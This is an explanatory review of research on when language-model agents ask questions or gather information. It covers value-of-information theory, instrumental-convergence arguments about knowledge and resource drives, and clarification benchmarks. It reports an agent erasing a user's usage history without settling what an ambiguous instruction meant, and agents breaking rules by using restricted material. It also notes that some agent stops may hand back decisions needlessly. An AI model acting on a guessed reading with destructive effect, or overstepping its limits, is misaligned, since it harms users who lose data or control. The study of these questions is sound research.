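# Information-seeking by language-model agents: what has been observed and what it shows

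## What is information worth to an agent that must pay for it?

A language-model agent is a computer system that uses a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, to carry out a task in several steps with tools. The tools may run code, search the web, open files or send a message to a person. Software called a harness passes observations to the model, carries out the actions it chooses and manages its memory. An agent repairing a program or booking a flight may work for minutes or hours, and much of that work is finding things out.

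An agent has three main ways to get information. It can ask a person, typically by putting a clarifying question to whoever set the task about something the request left out. It can query a source, such as a search engine, a database or a manual. Or it can try something in its environment and watch what happens, as a coding agent does when it runs a script to see where it fails. A question takes up a person's attention, a search takes time and computing power, and an experiment may use up part of the agent's interaction budget, the number of actions or queries it has for the task.

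Researchers have begun to measure how well agents judge when information is worth getting. Their interest is mostly practical, since users need an agent that asks enough questions to book the right flight but not so many that it becomes a nuisance. The subject also has an older theoretical side, because some arguments about advanced AI predict that capable agents will tend to acquire knowledge, and give up resources for it, almost whatever their goals are. Both the practical and the theoretical question require a standard for how much an agent should want to know, which decision theory provides.

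### The theorem

In 1957 the philosopher A. J. Ayer asked why a bettor should prefer a probability based on more evidence, if each probability is correct relative to its own evidence. For example, a horse may have one probability of winning given that the champion jockey will ride it, and another given that fact and many others. The statistician I. J. Good answered in a three-page note in 1967. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the idea further back, through a proof in Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey.

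Good's setting is simple. An agent has to choose one act $a$ from several. The payoff $U(a,s)$ depends on the act and on the state of the world $s$, which the agent does not know but to which it gives probabilities $P(s)$. If it chooses now, the best it can expect is

$$V_{\text{now}} = \max_a \sum_s P(s)\,U(a,s).$$

Suppose it can first observe a free signal $e$, such as the result of a test, then revise its probabilities by Bayes's rule and choose. Before it looks, it can expect

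$$V_{\text{informed}} = \sum_e P(e)\,\max_a \sum_s P(s\mid e)\,U(a,s).$$

The value of information is $V_{\text{informed}} - V_{\text{now}}$, the improvement in the agent's expected result if it learns something before choosing, ignoring any cost. The theorem is that this difference is never negative.

To prove this, let $g(a,e) = P(e)\sum_s P(s\mid e)\,U(a,s)$. Then $V_{\text{now}} = \max_a \sum_e g(a,e)$ and $V_{\text{informed}} = \sum_e \max_a g(a,e)$. For every signal $e$, the best act for that signal does at least as well as any act fixed in advance, so $V_{\text{informed}} \ge V_{\text{now}}$.

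In plain words, an agent that has looked can still do what it was going to do anyway. The difference is exactly zero when a single act is best whatever the signal turns out to be, and positive otherwise. (A related result of the early 1950s, from the statistician David Blackwell, compares two signals with each other. One is at least as valuable as the other in every decision problem exactly when adding noise to the first can reproduce the second.)

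### A file in one of two formats

An agent might have to open a file that has format A with probability 0.7 and format B with probability 0.3. Guessing the format correctly earns a reward of 1. If the agent guesses now, it will guess A, and its expected reward will be 0.7.

Now suppose the agent has a test that reports the right format 80% of the time. The test reports A with probability 0.62, which raises the agent's confidence in A to about 0.90. It reports B with probability 0.38, and the agent should then switch to B, which now has a probability of about 0.63. Since the agent follows the test either way, it is right 80% of the time, so its expected payoff is 0.80 and the test is worth 0.10.

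If the only change is that format A starts with probability 0.95, a report of B lowers that probability to about 0.83, and the agent still says A. Either report changes the agent's beliefs, but neither changes its answer. It therefore expects 0.95 with or without the test, and the same test is now worth nothing to it.

Now let the test cost 0.05.

| Probability of format A | Guess now | Guess after the test | Value of the test | Net value at a cost of 0.05 |
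|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.10 | +0.05 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | −0.05 |

The last column shows the net value of information, which is its value minus the cost of obtaining it. An agent should buy information when its net value is positive, and otherwise act. This test is worth 0.80 minus the agent's current confidence in its best guess, or zero if that confidence is already above 0.80, so at a price of 0.05 the agent should buy the test whenever its confidence is below 0.75.

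That threshold holds only for these stakes. If a correct guess pays 10, the test in the first row is worth 1.00, and the agent should pay up to that much. If a correct guess pays 0.40, the test is worth only 0.04, so the agent should decline it at 0.05, even though the agent is as unsure as before. This is why a rule like "ask when confidence falls below some level" works badly across tasks.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, make this complaint about existing language-model agents and build the net-value rule into a replacement. Their program prompts the model for probabilities over what the user might want. For each candidate question, it has the model predict the possible answers, re-estimate the probabilities after each one, and work out how much better the final choice would be. The agent asks the question with the highest net value if that value is positive;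 otherwise it acts. With GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on tasks ranging from guessing an animal to medical diagnosis, the method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. However, the surrounding program, not the model, compares the benefit of asking with the price, so the experiment supports the rule but doesn't show whether a model would follow it unaided.

### Knowing when to stop

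An agent can usually look more than once, so it needs a stopping rule, which is a condition for ending its search and acting. Suppose the agent with the 0.7 file can repeat the test at 0.05 a time, and the errors are independent from one run to the next. It should run the test once. If the report is A, its confidence in A is 0.90 and it should stop. If the report is B, its confidence in B is only 0.63 and another run is worth about 0.17, so it should run the test again. If the second report is also B, its confidence in B rises to 0.87 and it should stop. If the second report is A, the two reports cancel, its confidence in A returns to 0.7, and it should test again. On average this policy nets about 0.81, against 0.75 for exactly one test and 0.70 for none.

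The right amount of searching therefore depends on what the search turns up, and no fixed number of questions can match it. Valuing tests one at a time can also mislead. For the 0.95 file, one run is worth nothing, and so are two, since even two reports of B leave A slightly ahead. Three runs are worth about 0.018, because three reports of B would change the guess. That is less than the three would cost at 0.05 each, but more than they would cost at 0.001 each. Even at the lower price, an agent that looks only one step ahead would never begin. Dong and colleagues use a one-step calculation of this kind, which keeps the computation manageable. When sources differ in price and in what they may contain, the agent faces what economists treat as a problem of priced boxes, which has its own stopping rule.

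### Too little and too much

By this standard, an agent under-explores when it acts or settles on an answer while further information would still be worth more than it costs, for example by guessing at 0.7 confidence when it could buy a test for 0.05. It over-queries when it keeps searching, asking or testing even though the answer isn't worth its cost, for example by buying the same test when it is already at 0.95 confidence.

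Both definitions measure the value an agent can expect from information before seeing it. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) distinguishes this from the information's value once the agent has seen it, and the two differ sharply in the file example. With probability 0.62, the test result is A, and the agent gives the answer it would have given anyway, so the test appears to have added nothing. With probability 0.38, the result is B, and the agent switches to an answer worth about 0.26 more. The average over both results is the 0.10 given earlier. A researcher who counted every search that left the answer unchanged as unnecessary would therefore wrongly fault a sensible agent most of the time.

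Whether an agent is right to skip a test can depend on whether we use its own probabilities or the true frequencies. Suppose 70% of such files have format A, but the agent is overconfident, puts the figure at 95%, and skips the test. Skipping is correct given its beliefs, but under the true frequencies it lowers the expected payoff by 0.05. An agent that holds the right belief but ignores the price of the test makes a different mistake, which needs a different remedy. Researchers can't distinguish these mistakes by counting searches alone. They also need to know what the agent believed, or at least how confident it said it was.

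If a benchmark scores only whether the final answer is right and doesn't penalize searching, then under the conditions of the theorem, more searching can never lower the expected score. Such a benchmark can detect under-exploration, but it will miss over-querying unless the extra searching happens to lead the agent to a wrong answer.

That last possibility is real, because the theorem rests on conditions that an actual agent may not meet. Skyrms states these conditions in *The Value of Knowledge*. One is that the observation must not change the situation. He gives the example of an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello, whose job is to keep a match dry, lights it to check that it is dry. A coding agent can make much the same mistake by testing a deletion script on the only copy of a database.

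Another condition is that the agent expects to revise its beliefs correctly and then choose the best act in light of them. Without this condition, free information can do harm. An agent with the 0.95 file that takes the free test and trusts every report completely will be right 80% of the time instead of 95%, a loss of 0.15. Language models take in new evidence as text, and nothing guarantees that the result agrees with Bayes's rule, so experiments are needed to find out whether more information helps them.

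### Why no drive follows

The theorem proves only that a signal's value to a rational agent is at least zero, which doesn't imply that rational agents want knowledge. The value can be exactly zero, as it is for the 0.95 file, and then the agent has no reason to look. The theorem also assumes that the signal is free. If the agent must pay anything for a worthless signal, it has a reason to refuse it.

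The value of a fact also depends on the decision it informs. At the first set of odds, knowing a file's format is worth up to 0.30 to an agent that has to open the file, and nothing to an agent whose task does not involve it. Two agents with different tasks may each value many facts, hardly any of them the same. A drive to acquire knowledge is a stable tendency to spend resources on knowledge across many different goals and beyond what the present task needs. Concluding that agents would have such a drive requires a further claim about what most goals have in common.

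The computer scientist Steve Omohundro supplied one of the two best-known versions of such a claim. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), published in 2008, argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives", which it defines as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". These include a drive to acquire resources and a drive for a system to model its own operation, since it has to understand itself before it can improve itself. In the talk that presented the paper, Omohundro (2009, *AGI-08 Talk*) names the resources as space, time, free energy and matter, which help with almost any goal. His list has no separate entry for knowledge in general, so it is narrower than people sometimes suppose.

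In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) sets out the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some intermediate aims would help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Better reasoning is one such aim, and for similar reasons he expects agents to "tend to instrumentally value many kinds of information". He qualifies this heavily. An agent with reliable expert advice may need little knowledge of its own, and where knowledge takes time, effort or storage, an agent may prefer to know less. His example is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, fixes itself there permanently, and digests part of its own brain.

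Bostrom also describes an agent that gives up nothing by seeking more information. It wants only to make 32 paperclips, and once it has made them it could keep checking that there really are 32, as long as no other action offered it more. Each check is worth less than the one before, but still more than doing nothing. The agent keeps checking because it has a modest goal, some remaining doubt and nothing to lose by checking, even though it doesn't value knowledge for its own sake. At the other extreme, Bostrom thinks that an agent with fairly unbounded goals and a chance of becoming the first superintelligence would place a very high value on improving its own thinking. How far the general thesis holds is in dispute. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow has used decision theory to test it on an agent whose basic desires are drawn at random, and he doubts that most of the aims on Bostrom's list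 are convergent.

Bostrom dislikes the word "drive" for these tendencies because it suggests a psychological pull that people feel and sometimes resist. He points out that filing a tax return serves many human goals, but nobody would say that people have a drive to do it.

### Three things that look the same from outside

Imagine that an agent opens the manual before it guesses the file's format. At least three different explanations would fit.

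The agent may search out of a habit learned in training. If training rewarded transcripts in which the agent consulted a source first, it may consult one whenever a task resembles those in training, whether or not the source can help. This habit can produce excellent results on such tasks, but it can also continue unchanged when the price of information rises or the answer is already clear.

The agent may be doing instrumental information-seeking, which means seeking information because it helps with a goal the agent already has. If so, how much it searches should depend, at least roughly, on the calculated value of the information. It should read the manual at 0.7, skip it at 0.95 if reading costs anything, and read more when more is at stake.

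The agent may instead have a drive to acquire knowledge. It would then pay for the manual, and for other things worth knowing, under many different goals and even after its task stopped requiring them. Such a drive could come from curiosity, which is seeking information for its own sake, or from a standing expectation that knowledge will be useful later. The second source makes the drive harder to distinguish from instrumental information-seeking, because an agent that expects many future tasks could have sound instrumental reasons to learn things its present task does not need.

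Telling these apart takes experiments that separately vary what the agent must give up to get information, how useful the information is, and the agent's goal. Watching an agent search when it gives up nothing is a poor substitute, because even Good's ideal agent would then have no reason to refuse a useless look. An agent that opens the manual when the format is already settled may be acting from habit, from a drive to seek information, or because no other action would be more useful.

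## Do agents ask when a request leaves something out?

An incomplete request is the easiest case to study because someone already knows the missing fact. If a user asks an agent to calculate April's payroll but forgets to say which attendance file to use, the agent can find out with one question. Researchers can therefore take a task that agents can already do, delete a fact from the instructions, and see whether the agent asks for it or carries on without it.

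### Deleting facts from long tasks

*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, February 2026) built 285 incomplete tasks by removing information from tasks in three existing benchmarks: MCP-Atlas, which tests the use of many different tools; TheAgentCompany, which simulates office work at a software firm; and SWE-Bench Pro, which consists of repairs to real software. A language model split each set of instructions into separate facts about the goal, constraints, inputs or background. It estimated how much damage losing each fact would do and how easily an agent could guess it. It then deleted one or two facts, favouring those that mattered and were hard to guess.

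A model may wrongly classify a fact as essential, so Pu and colleagues also ran agents on the shortened tasks. They called a task "outcome-critical" if every run failed, "divergent" if results varied, and "benign" if the agents reliably worked out the missing fact. They discarded tasks that had turned into different but complete ones, as when "find all users aged 18 to 34" becomes "find all users".

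Agents asked questions by calling a tool named ask_user. Another language model played the user. It had the full instructions and was told to reveal only what they contained. The agents were warned that the task "may be missing critical information" and advised to use the tool, so they already knew that something might be missing and only had to work out what it was.

A task counted as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded. On MCP-Atlas, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 100% of the tasks with full instructions, 47% of the shortened ones without the tool, and 78% with it. The table gives the share of trials in which each model asked anything and, in brackets, the percentage points it gained from having the tool.

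| Model | MCP-Atlas | TheAgentCompany | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% (+32) | 87% (+6.5) | 81% (+22) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% (+32) | 79% (+5.9) | 11% (0) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% (+31) | 48% (+7.1) | no result |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% (+26) | 18% (+4.8) | 12% (+4) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% (+21) | 32% (+4.2) | 0% (−1) |

These models do ask, and the answers help, but how often they ask varies widely between models and between kinds of task. On MCP-Atlas, GPT-5.2 asked the user about 1.7 questions per trial and Sonnet 4.5 asked about 0.8, yet both gained 32 points, so GPT-5.2 seems to ask more than it needs to on this benchmark.

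On SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.2 asked often and went from 69% without the tool to 91% with it, while Sonnet 4.5 hardly asked and gained nothing. GPT-5.2's gain may overstate the benefit of asking, though. Without the tool, it solved none of the 31 outcome-critical tasks and all of the other 69, which is what we would see if Pu and colleagues had sorted the tasks by GPT-5.2's own runs. If they did, some of the improvement may come from a second try at tasks it had failed by bad luck. The other models solved between 26% and 45% of the same 31 tasks without the tool.

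Pu and colleagues also divide each model's gain by the number of questions it asked. Gemini 3 Pro had the best result in the study by this measure, gaining 0.24 points per question on TheAgentCompany, although it asked in only 18% of trials. However, this average favors agents that ask rarely. If an agent asks only when the gap is obvious, each question will look valuable, and the average won't reflect the useful questions it never asked. Opus 4.5 had a much lower average on the same tasks but a larger total gain. The differences are also small, since two points amount to about two of the 85 tasks in this set, which derive from only 13 originals.

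### Telling the agent that questions are costly

Pu and colleagues tested whether agents consider how much a question would inconvenience the user. They gave Sonnet 4.5 the MCP-Atlas tasks with one of three descriptions of the user added. In the first, the user was waiting in a live session to answer, and the agent was told not to guess. In the second, the user was working on other things but available. In the third, the user was a very busy executive, and the agent was told to interrupt only if going ahead would lead to a factual failure.

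| Description of the user | Questions in 300 trials | Gain in partial-credit score |
|---|---|---|
| Very busy executive | 124 | +16.7 |
| None | 186 | +23.3 |
| Busy but available | 241 | +23.8 |
| Waiting to answer | 266 | +25.6 |

Comparing the rows gives a rough idea of how much the extra questions helped. The first 124 added 16.7 points, the next 62 added 6.6, and the last 80 added only 2.3. An agent that dropped its least useful questions first would produce this pattern. Agents also asked more when the missing fact mattered more, with questions per trial ranging from 0.99 on outcome-critical tasks with the waiting user to 0.22 on benign tasks with the executive.

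This is encouraging, but it doesn't clearly show that the agent weighs the burden of asking. None of the descriptions quantifies that burden, and all of them include guidance on when to ask. An agent that merely followed the guidance would behave in much the same way. We also can't tell whether the agent asked the executive too little, because the experiment puts no value on the executive's time.

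### What goes wrong with the questions

In every trial that contained a question, a language model also looked for seven kinds of failure: poor wording, asking about the wrong thing, not using the answer, asking too much, asking too little, bad timing, and misreading the reply. It flagged GPT-5.2 for asking too much in 38% of these trials, compared with 8% for Gemini 3 Flash. It flagged Gemini 3 Flash more often for asking too little, in 31% of trials compared with 21% for GPT-5.2.

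Poor wording was the commonest fault, and the judge found it in 97% of GPT-5.2's trials. Most often the agent had packed several questions into one message. A user who dislikes interruptions might prefer that. (Whether the questions go after the right facts is a separate matter, with its own experiments.)

When the task failed, the rate of asking too little rose from 26% to 48% on average. These figures understate the problem because they exclude every trial in which the agent asked nothing.

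### Without a warning, and without an answer

The warning in LHAW may have prompted many of the questions. The sample requests in a later benchmark, *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), carry no such warning, and agents asked far less often. *AM-Bench* adapts 48 practical tasks, such as setting directory permissions or summarising access logs, and has seven versions of each. One version is complete, and the other six make the goal, the context or the constraints either ambiguous or missing. For example, one task was originally to count the lines in a file. The ambiguous version calls for "a suitable summary", and the version with no goal gives only the file's location.

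Huang and colleagues published 20,160 runs in October 2026. They ran five models (DeepSeek V4 Flash and V4 Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol, and GLM-5.3) in each of four harnesses, three times per version. If an agent asked a question, nobody answered it. GPT-5.5 identified the runs in which the agent explicitly asked for information or permission, and the researchers audited its labels.

| Problem with the request | Runs with a question | Task completed | Completed within the rules |
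|---|---|---|---|
| Goal missing | 31.8% | 13.8% | 12.5% |
| Goal ambiguous | 13.2% | 25.9% | 25.0% |
| Context missing | 15.6% | 21.0% | 19.4% |
| Context ambiguous | 11.7% | 30.4% | 27.8% |
| Constraints missing | 4.9% | 77.5% | 0.0% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 5.8% | 72.3% | 33.7% |

The agents finished 76.5% of runs within the rules when the request was complete. They asked for clarification an average of about 14% of the time when it was incomplete, and in fewer than a third of runs even when it had no goal.

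The figure for missing constraints partly reflects the test's design. Agents are still scored against a rule they never saw, and one sample request even encourages them to use any validation material "that appears useful", so they have little reason to suspect the rule exists or ask about it. The ambiguous version is fairer because the request still forbids secret material, while the tool descriptions make restricted files sound like part of the job. In that version, agents asked in 5.8% of runs and stayed within the rules in fewer than half.

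Huang and colleagues compared each run with runs of the same model and harness on the complete request, to see how many failures questions might have prevented. Among the failures that full information would probably have fixed, the agent had asked in only 37% when the goal was missing, 16.5% when context was missing, and 4.2% when constraints were missing. These rates suggest a great deal of under-exploration only if someone would have answered, and the Codex harness, for one, ran in a non-interactive mode. If an agent could tell that nobody was there, asking had no value and guessing was reasonable.

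### The same model in a different harness

Among the models, DeepSeek V4 Pro asked most often, in 18.2% of runs with incomplete requests, and GPT-5.6 Luna least often, in 6.8%. The harnesses differed more, but almost all of that variation came from NullClaw, where agents asked in 26.6% of runs, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three. When Huang and colleagues left NullClaw out, the models varied about three times as much as the harnesses did. Comparing whole harnesses can't show which feature of NullClaw leads agents to ask more often.

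The software's effect also differs by model. DeepSeek V4 Pro asked in 47.3% of runs in NullClaw and 3.0% in OpenClaw, while GPT-5.6 Sol asked more often in OpenClaw (19.4%) than in NullClaw (10.5%). A figure for how often a model asks therefore means little unless the software is named too. DeepSeek's roughly sixteenfold difference is also hard to reconcile with a fixed disposition to ask.

### What agents do instead

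Some agents keep searching, but in places that don't contain the answer. Huang and colleagues looked more closely at GLM-5.3 running in Codex and found that it consulted misleading sources in 75% of runs where the context was ambiguous. Across all models and harnesses, agents used about 181,000 tokens (the units of text a model processes) per run on requests with ambiguous context, compared with 107,000 on complete requests.

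Research agents do something similar. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) removed details such as the time period, the technical terms or the user's criteria from research questions, then gave the incomplete questions to DR Tulu, Tongyi DeepResearch and GPT-5.4 with search tools. The agents often failed to notice the gap, and often went ahead even when they did. Their searches ranged more widely, but relied less on the user's wording and more on the model's assumptions. Their reports met the user's needs less well, although the cited sources supported the claims about as well as they did with the complete questions. Extra searching is a poor substitute for asking the user because it can't reveal, for example, which period they had in mind.

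Other agents pick an interpretation. *ClarEval* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, gives the example of an instruction to "clean up" some data, which an agent may silently take to mean deleting every row with a missing value. Some agents announce their assumption, and some ask a question too general to get a useful reply, such as whether the user can provide more details. In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026), agents that had lost the rule for sorting objects into boxes sometimes chose a box when they could have asked for the rule.

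Vague wording may be worse than missing information. When Pu and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Flash on TheAgentCompany, it solved 30% of the tasks when they deleted a fact, but only 19% when they replaced it with a vague phrase like "the file". They suggest that a vague phrase leads the agent to guess confidently, while a missing fact is easier to notice.

An agent's failure to ask is harder to notice when its guess turns out well. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes cases in which an agent happened to choose the harmless reading of an ambiguous instruction without mentioning the ambiguity, and calls this "safety-by-luck". In another case, a Claude Opus model was told to "clear each one up" for three items. It erased one, a usage history, without settling what the phrase meant, then asked about the other two only because it couldn't find them.

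### Noticing a gap and acting on it

An agent that guesses may not have noticed that information was missing, or it may have noticed and gone ahead anyway. Some evidence for the second explanation comes from ordinary question answering. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, found that models often recognise an ambiguous question when told to judge whether it is ambiguous, but overwhelmingly answer it directly when given only the question. They were even less likely to ask for clarification when supplied with retrieved documents. However, being told to look for ambiguity may itself cause a model to find it, so the models may not have noticed the ambiguity while answering.

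Agents sometimes respond to their own uncertainty. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026), a model has to place the piece that its partner describes. All three models tested with images asked a question instead of placing a piece more often when their stated beliefs were spread more widely over the possible pieces. But this tendency was too weak for them to ask reliably when uncertain.

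Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, tried to make agents ask more reliably when they judge a request incomplete. He gave five models online shopping and household tasks, half of them with details removed. In the basic version, the agent states its confidence after each action, and the prompt advises it to seek clarification if the goal is ambiguous. In the other version, the agent also rates how incomplete the request is, from 0 to 1, and must ask if the rating is 0.5 or more. The table shows how often each agent asked when the request was actually incomplete.

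| Model | Shopping, advice only | Shopping, with the rule | Household, advice only | Household, with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 9% | 11% | 26% | 48% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10% | 70% | 90% | 93% |
| GLM-4.7 | 30% | 83% | 5% | 61% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 6% | 51% | 30% | 74% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% | 26% | 20% | 73% |

GLM-4.7 went from 5% to 61% on the household tasks, so it could detect many gaps that it had previously passed over. The experiment can't show whether agents act on uncertainty of their own accord, because the rule requires them to.

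How much the rule helps also depends on how accurate the rating is. On the shopping tasks, only 27% of GPT-5.1's requests for clarification concerned an incomplete request, compared with about 50% if it had asked at random. The threshold matters a great deal too. When Matsnev raised it to 0.75, the share of incomplete household requests that GPT-5.1 asked about fell from 48% to 4%.

Checking for gaps may lower an agent's task success even when it asks nothing. Average task success was 28.6% in the basic version and 27.0% with the rule, but this small difference may be due to chance. Matsnev attributes it to the agents using some of their reasoning to check whether the request was complete, which left less for the task.

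### Questions in ordinary use

In these experiments the researchers knew which requests were incomplete because they had made them so. Requests in real use aren't marked as complete or incomplete. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports on about 500,000 interactive sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. Users also interrupted it more often as tasks became more complex, but the rate of interruptions rose more slowly.

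Anthropic found that Claude asks for clarification more often than users interrupt it, and twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones. People often misreport these findings. A blog post called *Claude Code Auto Mode*, for example, applies the factor of two to the wrong comparison, saying that Claude stops for clarification "twice as often as humans interrupt it".

Anthropic also sorted the reasons why Claude stopped, using a sample of 500,000 completed turns. The most common were these:

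| Why Claude stopped | Share |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Only 13% of stops were for a vague or incomplete request, although stops for missing credentials also involve something the user had left out. The largest group, in which Claude offers a choice between approaches, is harder to classify. Claude may be asking about a preference the user never stated, or it may be handing back a decision it could easily have made.

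The increase with complexity suggests that Claude has, in Anthropic's words, "some calibration about its own uncertainty", but it could have other explanations. A complex task contains more decisions, so an agent that asked about a fixed proportion of them would also ask more. Anthropic also trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous, and product features, such as a mode for planning before acting, may add questions.

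The data cover one product, used mostly for programming, from late 2025 to early 2026. Claude rated the complexity of each task and classified the reason for each stop, and privacy rules kept Anthropic's researchers from checking the sessions by hand. Nobody measured whether the questions were necessary, and Anthropic acknowledges that some may not have been. A rising rate of questions could therefore mean that Claude can detect when it needs help, or that it interrupts people needlessly more often on difficult tasks.

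## Do agents ask for the facts that matter?

An agent can ask many questions about the wrong things, so counting questions doesn't show how useful they are. Information is valuable only if it could change what the agent does. To judge a question, a researcher therefore has to know whether the best decision depends on the answer. This is usually impossible to calculate, but planning problems are an exception. A researcher can run a solver, which is a program that finds the best plan from a complete description of a problem, once with a fact and once without it, and check whether the best plan changes.

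*From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea in Ask2Decide, a benchmark of 43 planning tasks released in November 2026. The tasks include routing vehicles, scheduling jobs and assigning nurses. The agent gets a short request and a set of records. The operator, who wants the plan, knows several facts about the day that the request and records omit or get wrong. The agent can question the operator, run a solver and submit a plan. It is told that its first plan will count, so it should ask before it plans. If the operator rejects that plan, the agent may revise it up to twice.

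The operator answers questions about specific objects, such as "When does vehicle 1 have to be back?", but not general ones such as "Any other constraints?" Without this rule, an agent could collect every hidden fact with one question.

### Two deadlines, one of which matters

In one task, the agent plans door-to-door rides for two vehicles and tries to minimize the total distance. According to the records, vehicle 1 can stay out until 11:40, but today it has to be back by 10:00. Vehicle 2 has a deadline of 10:40. The agent doesn't know about either deadline. Only vehicle 1's deadline changes the best plan, although the two sound equally important.

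Tang and colleagues call the second deadline a "twin" of the first. A twin has the same form as a fact that matters but concerns a different object and has no effect on the best plan. An agent that asks about everything will learn both facts, but one that works out what its plan depends on should learn the facts that matter more often than their twins.

To decide which facts are relevant, the solver calculates a regret for each one:

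$$\Delta_h(S) = \min_{x}\,\max\{\ell(x;\theta_S),\ \ell(x;\theta_{S\cup\{h\}})\}$$

Here $h$ is the fact in question, $S$ is the set of other hidden facts the agent already knows, and $\theta_S$ is the planning problem as the agent sees it. Adding $h$ to what the agent knows gives $\theta_{S\cup\{h\}}$. The loss $\ell(x;\theta)$ is 1 if plan $x$ is infeasible. Otherwise it is the fraction by which the plan falls short of the best one, capped at 1.

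An agent that doesn't know $h$ has to choose one plan for both possible problems. For each plan, the solver takes the larger of its losses on the two problems. The regret is the smallest of these values across all plans. If the regret is zero, one plan is best for both problems, and learning $h$ can't improve the decision.

Regret is calculated from the worse case, so unlike the value of information, it doesn't require probabilities. That suits these tasks, because nobody knows how likely a vehicle is to have an unrecorded deadline.

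A fact's regret depends on what else the agent knows. The 10:00 deadline has a regret of 0.353 for an agent that knows only the records, so even the safest plan could be about 35% longer than necessary. That regret falls to 0.007 if the agent also knows all the other hidden facts. A 25-minute limit on each ride has a regret of 0 for an agent that knows only the records, but 0.141 once the agent knows the other facts. An agent therefore can't rank its questions once and ask them in that order. Tang and colleagues count a fact as relevant if either regret is above zero, and as a twin only if both are zero.

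A fact can also affect the result without affecting the decision. In a task about blending candy, the true price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800, but the best blend stays the same. An agent that never asks about this price will still choose the best blend but get the profit wrong.

### What four models found out

Tang and colleagues ran each model once on every task, with a simulated operator. They also gave each model all the hidden facts at the start and had it submit a single plan, to separate failures of asking from failures of planning.

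| Model | Questions per task | First plan infeasible | Average loss of first plan | Average loss with all facts given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 0.80 | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 0.82 | 0.26 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 0.98 | 0.17 |

Tang and colleagues report that when models had all the facts, only 5% to 28% of their plans were infeasible. These percentages look slightly too high. An infeasible plan has a loss of 1, so an average loss of 0.03 over 43 tasks allows at most one such plan, or about 2%. The models can mostly solve these problems once they know what the problems are. The main exception is a group of 17 large tasks, where DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had a loss of 0.59 even with every fact.

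The twins show how well the models chose their questions. The next table gives the share of facts each model learned before its first plan, including facts the operator volunteered.

| Model | Relevant facts | Twins | Relevant facts, large tasks | Twins, large tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 52% | 41% | 37% | 39% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 39% | 32% | 31% | 33% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43% | 38% | 26% | 27% |
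| GLM-5.3 Flash | 3% | 0% | not reported | not reported |

The three models that regularly asked questions learned 39% to 52% of the relevant facts and 32% to 41% of the twins. This preference for relevant facts is weak, and it disappears on the large tasks. It is also uncertain, since the 95% intervals for GPT-6.1 Sol overlap, at 42% to 63% for relevant facts and 30% to 53% for twins. The results are similar when counting only the facts that a model specifically asked about.

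The comparison with twins is somewhat unfair to the agents, though. The 10:40 deadline for vehicle 2 didn't matter, but a 9:30 deadline might have, and the agent couldn't know which it was without asking. In most tasks, regret is calculated only from the recorded value and the true one, not from other values the agent might reasonably have worried about. So it can be sensible to ask about a twin even if the answer doesn't help, and even an ideal agent would ask about some of them.

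This doesn't excuse agents for never learning relevant facts. The operator could send up to 15 messages, and the benchmark didn't penalize questions. On average the models asked far fewer than 15 and then submitted plans that nobody could carry out, which is under-exploration by the standard set out earlier.

Asking more questions isn't enough either. GPT-6.1 Sol asked roughly 11 questions per large task but learned only two or so of the roughly six hidden facts before its first plan. These tasks contain many named flights, ships or clients, and the operator has notes on only a few of them. A real dispatcher would probably also answer a general question like "is anything different today?", but the benchmark rules this out, so the results apply to agents that have to guess what to ask about.

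### Real people leave things out

Most benchmarks of this kind use a language model to play the user. To check how realistic that is, Tang and colleagues had 19 people play the operator in 79 sessions covering 22 of the smaller tasks, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the agent. They compared these people with a default simulator, a language model given the hidden facts and the rules for answering.

People and the default simulator differed most in how they replied to a wrong plan. People left out the fact that would correct it in 43% of their replies, often saying only that the plan was wrong, while the simulator left it out in 7%. An agent facing this simulator can therefore submit a bad plan without asking any questions and usually get the missing fact along with the rejection.

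| Operator | First plan infeasible | Final plan infeasible | First plan infeasible when the operator gave every fact at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 32.9% | 7.6% | 6.3% |
| Default simulator | 48.5% | 6.1% | 3.0% |

The simulator made the agent look worse at first and better in the end. Even without that effect, final plans are a poor measure of how well an agent asks for information, because a rejection also gives it information. In the main experiment, GLM-5.3 Flash asked almost no questions, yet revisions cut its average loss from 0.98 to 0.62.

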